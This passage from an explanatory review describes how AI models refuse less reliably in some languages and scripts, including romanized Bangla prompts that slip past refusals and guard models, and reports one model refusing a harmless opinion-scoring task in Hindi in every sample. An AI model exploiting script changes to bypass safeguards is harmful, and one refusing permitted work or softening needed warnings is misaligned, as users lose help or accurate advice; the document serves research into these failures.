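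The configurations gave unsafe answers to between 2.3% and 28.1% of the requests. Such a rate mixes several causes, so the researchers separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty together. Here the model takes the place of the pupil, the request takes the place of the question, and a safe answer counts as correct. For request i, configuration j and language L,

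P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] ),

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for how well that particular model does in the language. The request's hardness in English is β, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, and τ is the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language. The factor α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

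Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, a request has a hardness of 0, and α is 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is 0.2 less robust in Swahili and the language adds 0.3 to the difficulty, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this request also has a gap of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. An overall refusal rate for Swahili would hide the difference between this request and those without such a gap.

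The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because a harder language would produce the same answers as a set of requests that all became harder. The researchers therefore chose 40 requests whose difficulty changed little between languages as fixed points, and assumed that most of the other gaps were small. The request-specific gaps seem to capture something real, because including them raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.94 on a randomly held-out fifth of the data.

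### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Changing the randomness setting made little difference to a model's safety, so the 22 are largely repeated measurements of a few models. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues counted each model once, English was the least safe language in six of the 16 models.

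Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of English requests and 18.8% of Bengali ones. In the reasoning versions, the rates were 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

A model can look safe because it misunderstands a request, so the researchers checked Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages and found signs of misunderstanding in about 2% of them. Excluding those answers changed the rates by less than one point. The check would have missed answers that engaged with a request but misread part of it. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the models that did worst in English, and found pairs with detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource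 language.

English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second collection of harmful requests. Eight Grok configurations that had shown this pattern on the first collection did not show it on XSafety, while eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the requests.

English is not always the safest language, as it would be if safety training in English simply weakened when transferred to other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues do not explain the mechanism, but suggest that developers may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness may also transfer imperfectly. A model trained strongly in English to give full answers, but only weakly to refuse, could readily help with a harmful request in English and be more hesitant in Bengali.

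Other evidence shows the more familiar pattern, in which models are less safe in lower-resource languages. On MultiJail, GPT models often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured how often closed models let harmful requests through to their tools. The average was 24.9% in English, 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2% in lower-resource languages. A model that let a request through could still refuse in its final answer, but these results make a general safety advantage for low-resource languages unlikely.

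### Mistranslations and other gaps in single requests

Gaps on individual requests were most common in the languages with the least data. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Javanese and Swahili mostly use Latin letters, unlike five of the other seven, so sharing an alphabet with English did not prevent these gaps.

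Token count explained almost nothing either. The correlation between a request's gap and its token count relative to the English version was 0.01. The researchers counted tokens for every model with OpenAI's tokenizer, which is only a rough guide to how Claude or Gemini splits the text.

Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but mistakes mattered much more among the largest gaps. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of those 40 had gaps among the 50 largest, when about two would be expected by chance. One of the six turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling medicine.

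Seven of the 15 largest gaps came from one request, how to hot-wire a car, in seven languages. The Bengali version asks about warming the car, which may explain its gap. But the gaps were also this large in Italian, Korean and Swahili, which suggests that models refuse the English version unusually often, perhaps because English speakers use the verb "hot-wire" mainly for theft.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in theft, weapons and other physical harms, which would fit earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average was 4.0 for theft, 2.7 for weapons and 2.2 for discrimination, but the theft average falls to about 2.1 without the seven versions of the car request. The difference between weapons and discrimination remains, but it is small.

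Some perfectly translated requests also had large gaps. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found that 12 involved a foreign concept, such as a US Social Security number, or sounded less threatening in the second culture. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found similar gaps outside safety. In another language, 48.3% of the questions in a mathematics test and 31.8% of those in a general knowledge test were significantly harder or easier than expected from their English versions.

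### The same Bangla request in two scripts

Giving models the same requests in Bengali script and in Latin letters isolates the effect of script, much as comparing Serbian's two alphabets does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists romanized text among known failure patterns in multilingual safety.

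In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues measured this for Bangla (Bengali) in October 2026. They collected 10,245 prompts from six sources, used a translation model to romanize them, and set aside 2,049 for testing. They also made a mixed version by replacing about 40% of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

Six models first had to label each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The "unsafe" prompts in the table are the offensive, harmful and severe ones, including insults that don't ask for help. The models then answered the unsafe prompts, and other models judged the answers. The last two columns give compliance rates on the harmful and severe prompts. All figures are percentages.

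| Model | Unsafe labelled safe, Bangla script | Unsafe labelled safe, romanized | Compliance, Bangla script | Compliance, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 87.8 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 21.9 |
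| Average | 47.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 |

Romanization made every model label more unsafe prompts as safe, though the change in Gemma was small. Mixing in foreign words, which left most of the letters in Bangla, raised the average rate of this error only from 47.0% to 49.1%. Replacing many of the words therefore had less effect than romanizing all of them.

Four models complied more often with romanized requests, raising their average from about 36% to 41%. Average compliance across all six models didn't rise, because Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, complied much less. Command A+ also answered only 25% of the romanized offensive prompts appropriately, compared with 71% in Bangla script, and TigerLLM answered 33%, compared with 76%. The right response to these prompts was usually a helpful answer, so the two models probably complied less because they did not understand the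 romanized text. The other four understood enough to help and refused less.

Across all unsafe prompts, the share of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% to 68.0%. This figure is more reliable than the compliance rates because the two main judges agreed on whether a response was appropriate in 81.9% of cases, but on whether it complied in only 48.2%. A third model settled the disagreements.

The loss was greatest on prompts translated from English test requests. On those from MultiJail, the share of appropriate responses fell by 19.3 percentage points when the prompts were romanized. On prompts that native writers based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, it fell by less than one point, but only 53.9% of responses were appropriate even in Bangla script. Perhaps safety training in English had carried over to the translated requests in Bangla script, so their share of appropriate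 responses had further to fall. However, the native set had only 108 test prompts.

### Training in one script and testing in the other

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier, which provides a direct test of whether risk judgments transfer between scripts. They fine-tuned separate versions of MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter encoder for Indian languages, each on a single written form of the same prompts.

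The version trained in Bangla script labelled 88.5% of the test prompts correctly in that script but only 43.3% when they were romanized. The version trained on romanized text scored 81.9% on romanized prompts and 46.3% on Bangla script. Labelling every prompt as safe would score 34.1%, so only a little of what either version learned carried over. Training on all three forms together produced scores of 88.9% on Bangla script and 85.9% on romanized prompts.

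MuRIL's pretraining included pairs of texts in native script and Latin letters. Even so, training it to judge requests in one script did little to improve its judgments in the other. Transfer was much weaker than the overlap between large models' representations of Serbian in its two alphabets might suggest. A larger model might do better because it would represent the two forms more similarly and training on a few thousand examples would change it less.

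Guard models, which are separate models that screen a request before the main model answers it, showed a similar weakness. PolyGuard let through 32.7% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% of the romanized ones. For IndicGuard, which was trained for Indian languages, the share rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 let through slightly fewer unsafe prompts when they were romanized, but the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.0% to 19.8%.

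### Messages to a maternal health service in India

Besides refusing harmful requests, a safe model in a health service needs to notice when an ordinary message describes an emergency. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian nonprofit by pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers. The messages were in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized.

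Eight models labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. Their scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of each label's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on messages in native script and 75.9 on romanized ones, while Qwen3-80B fell from 78.2 to 70.5. The losses from romanization were often largest in Nepali, where they reached 24 points, and even the Indian-language model Sarvam lost nearly 7 points overall.

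People who type in Latin letters might write about different problems or give fewer details, so the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts of each language. Even with the same content, romanization lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points.

In most of the errors, the models called a message too vague. Across the four best models, this happened with 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script and 25.2% in Latin letters. The share of emergencies they recognised hardly changed, from 66.8% to 65.4%, and they dismissed fewer emergencies as harmless. The harm depends on how the service handles messages that the model calls vague. A follow-up question would take a mother a few minutes, but a wait for staff could delay urgent care.

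Khullar and colleagues estimate that the loss could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this organisation. They multiply the 41 million people it has served by the share of romanized messages and an average loss of 8.6%, which assumes one message per person. The study used past messages and did not affect any patient's care.

### Understanding a message and judging it

The researchers then asked whether the models failed to understand romanized messages or understood them and still chose the wrong label. They had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reasoning showed an adequate understanding of the message. In the translated health prompts, Qwen understood 92% of the romanized Hindi messages that it labelled wrongly, but only about 31% of those in Kannada and Telugu.

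They also selected pairs in which Qwen seemed to understand both versions. On these, it scored 74.8 in native script, the same as in English, and 70.9 in Latin letters. Romanization lowered the score by almost four points even when comprehension appeared intact. This selection doesn't fully rule out misunderstanding, since reasoning that gets the main symptom right may still miss a detail that the label depends on. But the drop resembles the refusal failures in low-resource languages, where a model's activations often contain a signal of harm that is too weak to produce a refusal.

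Converting the romanized messages back into native script removed nearly all the loss. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, above its score on messages people had written in native script, and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. GPT-4o did the conversion, so it could evidently read most of the messages it had misjudged in Latin letters. It may also have tidied up spelling and grammar, in which case some of the improvement came from cleaner text.

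Adding conversion to every triage request worked less well. When GPT-4o had to convert each message, reason about it and then choose a label, the share of romanized emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it took these extra steps only for messages it had first called too vague, the share rose to 69.3%. A remedy for the script gap can therefore make risk judgments worse, and developers could miss this if they tested the remedy separately from the judgments.

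### Tokens, training data or spelling?

Splitting text into more tokens is unlikely to be the main reason the models did worse on romanized text. Indian scripts often take more tokens than Latin letters, as with the Devanagari names in the experiment on matching people, yet the models did better in native script. Where the splits fall could still matter, because unusual spellings can break up words that safety behaviour relies on, but neither the Bangla nor the Indian study tested this.

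Kabir and colleagues suspect that irregular spelling is the explanation. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, and it merges sounds that the Bangla alphabet keeps apart, including three consonants that all become *s*. This could lead a model to misread a request. But after training on all three forms, their classifier reached 85.9% on romanized prompts, only three points below its score in Bangla script. Most of the information needed to judge the requests must therefore survive romanization.

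Both controlled comparisons also used machine-romanized text, which is probably more regular than what people type. Models still did worse on it than on native script, so personal variation in spelling can't be the only cause. That variation may add to the problem in well-resourced languages. For Hindi and Punjabi, the gap between scripts was larger in real messages than in the machine-romanized set, while for Kannada and Telugu it was large in both.

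A shortage of relevant training data fits the results best. Examples in Latin letters largely fixed the Bangla classifier, while the same examples in Bangla script did not. A shortage would also explain why models misunderstood romanized Kannada and Telugu more than romanized Hindi. The shortage needn't affect every stage of training. A model may have seen enough romanized Hindi online to understand it, but too little in post-training to apply the same judgment to it as to Hindi in Devanagari.

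The three causes are hard to separate because rare spellings produce rare sequences of tokens. Researchers could separate them better by having native speakers type the same harmless and emergency messages freely, converting these to one consistent Latin spelling, and then fine-tuning models on equal amounts of each version. If consistent spelling removed the gap without fine-tuning, irregular spelling would be the main cause. If the gap closed only after fine-tuning on either version, the main cause would be scarcity.

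### Refusal results that developers publish

*Section 8*, a third party's summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful single requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These languages use six writing systems, so a different script alone evidently does little to weaken refusals in a frontier model. The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on *AIR-BENCH Live* support this. However, because the overall failure rate is only about 2%, one language could have twice as many failures as another and their scores would still differ by only a point or two. All seven languages also have more data than Javanese or Yoruba.

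Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports in its summary that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The summary doesn't break this result down by language.

Anthropic released the next version in November, announcing it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Multilingual support*, also from Anthropic, lists Fable 5.2's scores as 99.4% of the English level in Hindi and 99.2% in Bengali and Swahili. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 96.6% in Hindi and 95.4% in Bengali. These scores appear to measure general ability rather than refusals, and the Indian messages show that a model can understand a text and still judge it less accurately in one script. A single figure for Hindi, for ability or refusals, can't show how a model treats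 people who type it in Latin letters, as most of the Hindi speakers who wrote to the maternal health service did.

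## The values Claude expresses in twenty languages

When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a new job or how to settle a quarrel with a friend, the model can encourage them, warn them or question their assumptions. These answers express different values, though none of them is wrong. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured such differences across 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

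"Values" here refers to properties of Claude's answers. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic's caveat that the study does not imply that Claude intrinsically holds values.

### From conversations to four axes

The study started from 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had found in conversations with older Claude models. That paper counted as a value any normative consideration that an answer stated or demonstrated. Many of the values meant nearly the same thing, so Anthropic's researchers merged them by hand into 339.

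They then sampled conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and among the 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation, making about 105 million judgments in all. The analysis also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

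These extra labels served as controls. If Hindi speakers asked for more wedding speeches and Russian speakers for more criticism of essays, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it treated every request identically. The researchers therefore adjusted for task, topic and the user's values. In outline, let y(c, v) be 1 if value v is present in conversation c and 0 if it is absent. The adjustment leaves a remainder,

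e(c, v) = y(c, v) − (the rate expected from the task, topic and user's values),

and dimensionality reduction approximates the 339 remainders of each conversation with four numbers:

e(c, v) ≈ s₁(c)·w₁(v) + s₂(c)·w₂(v) + s₃(c)·w₃(v) + s₄(c)·w₄(v).

Each weight w measures how much a value contributes to an axis, and each s is the conversation's position on that axis. Values that tend to appear together, such as warmth and encouragement, get similar weights. A language's profile is the average position of its conversations on each axis. The table shows the four axes, some of the values that contribute most to each end, and the languages in which Claude leaned furthest toward that end.

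| One end | Furthest in | Other end | Furthest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodation, adaptability) | Arabic | Caution (responsible guidance, harm reduction) | English |
| Warmth (encouragement, positive framing) | Hindi, Arabic | Rigor (accuracy, transparency) | English, Russian |
| Depth (nuance, critical thinking) | English | Brevity (compliance, accommodation) | Arabic |
| Candor (honesty, intellectual humility) | Dutch | Execution (results orientation, optimization) | Indonesian |

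The values Claude expressed varied most between languages on the warmth–rigor and candor–execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and more humour, and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

The four rows of the table are not independent, because accommodation contributes to both deference and brevity. If Claude accommodated Arabic speakers more, that alone would shift Arabic's position on two axes. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. Claude's answers in Dutch may therefore be unusually candid without being less focused on results.

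### How much the axes capture

The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture about 1.2% (4/339), so the axes reflect real patterns in which values occur together. But they don't capture the other 85% of the variation, so two languages with the same profile could still differ in many individual values.

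Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

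Differences between languages need to be read the same way. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the standard error of its average is about 0.008 standard deviations. A gap of 0.03 between two languages would be statistically significant, but a random conversation in the warmer language would be warmer than a random conversation in the other only 51% of the time. A language can therefore rank as the warmest even if nobody would notice the difference in a single answer.

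Rankings can also mislead when the averages are close. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leaned most towards rigor, but its figures suggest that Opus 4.6 did. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor. Because the three samples are equal in size, their averages must sum to zero, so Opus 4.7 should average only about 0.07 towards rigor.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

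Sonnet 4.6 labelled the answers in all 20 languages, and it may not have applied the same standard in each. Hindi, for example, has polite forms of address that English lacks. If Sonnet 4.6 counts these forms as warmth, Hindi answers will look warmer even when a Hindi speaker would find them neutral. The controls can't remove this error, because the same model also labelled the users' values.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The translation test is sensible because a translated conversation should get the same labels as the original. However, a translator may also change the tone, which would make a reliable labeller look inconsistent or hide an unreliable one's faults.

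The descriptions of behaviour, such as "humor and playfulness", need more caution than the labels. Claude wrote a short account of how each value appeared, and the researchers grouped similar accounts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance for what appears to be the same tool, warns researchers to treat such descriptions as interpretations rather than objective measurements. It adds that Claude will find something to report in every conversation if a question requires it to. The 339 labels mostly avoid this problem because "absent" was always an option.

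Even if the labels are accurate, Claude's candor in Dutch has more than one possible explanation. Part of it was admitting its own errors, so Claude may have been more honest in Dutch, or it may have made more mistakes that users pointed out. Controlling for users' values could also hide real differences. A friendly answer may lead the user to write more warmly in the next message, and adjusting for the user's warmth would then remove some of the effect of Claude's own warmth.

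### Reading the profiles by script

Sharing a script doesn't obviously make languages similar on these axes. Dutch and Indonesian both use Latin letters but are at opposite ends of the candor–execution axis. Russian is near English on warmth and rigor despite its Cyrillic alphabet. Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic, which are unrelated and have different scripts. Claude might be warmer in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, as these two don't, but Russian is an exception.

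This comparison uses only the published extremes and is not a statistical test. Some language must come first and another last on every axis, whatever the cause. If 12 of the 20 languages used the Latin alphabet and script had no effect, both ends of an axis would still be Latin-script languages 35% of the time (12/20 × 11/19). The contrast between Dutch and Indonesian therefore shows only that a common alphabet doesn't guarantee similar values. Script or shared tokens could still have a moderate effect.

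Full profiles for all 20 languages would allow a proper comparison. Researchers could measure the distance between every two languages,

d(L, M) = √( Σ (x_k(L) − x_k(M))² ),

where x_k(L) is the average position of language L on axis k and the sum runs over the four axes. That gives 190 pairs. They could then ask whether pairs with the same script are closer together than other pairs with similar token overlap, kinship and amounts of training data. Each language appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the usual significance tests would exaggerate the evidence. Shuffling the script labels among the languages thousands of times would show how often chance produces an equally large difference. Twenty languages would still reveal only a fairly strong effect, however many conversations each one contributes.

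Giving Claude the same Hindi messages in Devanagari and in Latin letters would avoid most of these confounders.

### Possible causes

Anthropic doesn't know which properties of its training data produce the differences. One possibility is the amount of data, because training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more of it. The profiles partly fit this idea. English is at the caution end, the depth end and, with Russian, the rigor end, as one would expect if training encouraged these values but had less effect in other languages. But Claude was most candid in Dutch, which has far less data than English, and warmth, which Anthropic also wants Claude to express, was strongest in Hindi and Arabic.

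A model may also learn a more formal manner in a language if much of its training text in that language is professional writing. Claude may be following conversational norms too, such as how directly people criticise each other's work. Its answers would then vary between languages even if post-training had reached every language equally.

The three models in the sample offer a way to separate some of these causes. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, Claude's average position moved 0.33 standard deviations towards caution. Researchers could calculate how much of this change appeared in each language:

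reach(L) = [x(Opus 4.7, L) − x(Opus 4.6, L)] / [x(Opus 4.7, English) − x(Opus 4.6, English)],

where x is the average position on the deference–caution axis. A value of 1 for Arabic would mean that Claude became as much more cautious in Arabic as in English, and 0.5 would mean half as much. Arabic politeness and any constant bias in the Arabic labels would affect both models and largely cancel out. With about 5,000 conversations per model and language, the standard error of each change would be about 0.02, small enough to tell half the effect from all of it if the change in English was near the average.

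Comparing these values with each language's script, token overlap and amount of training data would tell us more about transfer than the profiles alone. It would not prove that the change came from English, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 in several languages and the models may differ in their pretraining data.

### The same questions in translation

Real conversations show how Claude treats people in practice, but users ask different things. A small experiment in March 2026 instead used one set of prompts, translated into four languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The experimenter gave them to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two of the Claude models in Anthropic's study (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). Each model had to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", and the experimenter averaged 20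 answers per topic and language.

Arabic prompts had broadly similar effects across the models, generally lowering scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raising those for religion, Islam and Christianity. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. These shifts could arise if a model treats the language as a cue to the writer's or reader's likely opinions, much as Simplified characters changed answers about Taiwan. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which a model imitating average opinion in China would probably not do.

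Scores varied more between languages in the larger models. The average standard deviation was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the experiment doesn't show that larger models are less consistent.

Sonnet 4.6 gave most topics between 60 and 70 points in every language except Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. Yet Hindi was one of the two languages in which Anthropic found Claude warmest. Warmth in ordinary conversations evidently doesn't predict whether a model will state an opinion when asked directly.

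The experimenter acknowledges that translation can change a prompt's meaning, that one number is a poor summary of a judgment, and that the topics and languages were few. Repeating a prompt 20 times measures only the randomness in a model's answers. Without paraphrases in the same language, it is unclear how much of each shift came from the language and how much from the wording.

A model can also stay on the same side of a question when the language changes. The Argument, an online magazine, found that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. The World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, includes the statement that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. Models often declined to give an opinion on it, but those that gave one typically agreed strongly, compared with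 only 12% of the people surveyed. If English post-training contributes to these answers, it seems to carry a general outlook into other languages while still allowing the language to affect particular answers.

Researchers can also vary language and culture separately. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages and examined the effects of both the prompt's language and an explicit cultural framing. If a model gives the same answer to an English question framed for Egypt as to an unframed question in Arabic, the language is probably acting as a cue to the culture. If only the Arabic question changes the answer, a difference in training between the languages becomes more likely.

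### Which differences are desirable

*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and is meant to be the final authority on them. The July study notes that the constitution includes warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, so Anthropic is unsure how much of the variation is desirable. The study gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

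The case for allowing differences is that no language has a neutral manner. hilaryan (2026), a product manager who works on multilingual software, argues in *One Model, Many Personalities* that making Claude as rigorous in every language as it is in English would also be a bias, and possibly a worse one. Deference in Arabic and warmth in Hindi may partly reflect how people expect to be addressed. Forcing languages to behave alike can also do harm. For example, methods that pulled a model's representations of different languages closer together made it worse at answering questions about local life.

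The text that developers happened to collect in a language is not a reliable guide to how its speakers want a model to treat them. hilaryan expects that some of the variation between languages comes from such accidents of data collection, and wants people who live in the places affected to help decide which differences to keep. Anthropic likewise says that this decision would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

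Differences between languages matter more if they change the substance of an answer as well as its manner. A Hindi answer that praises the business plan before explaining that its sales forecast is unrealistic gives the same warning as a blunt Russian one. A Hindi answer that leaves out the warning gives the user worse advice. The four axes can't distinguish the two Hindi answers, because both would score as warm. Developers could give Claude plans with known flaws in each language and count how many flaws it mentions. They could also ask native speakers how serious the answers make the flaws sound, because a phrase that is mild in one language can be severe criticism in another.

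Speakers of one language will not all want the same treatment, either. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and a student in Morocco and a shop owner in Oman may differ in how blunt they want criticism to be. A developer that adjusts Claude's manner for Arabic as a whole would still be guessing what each of them wants.
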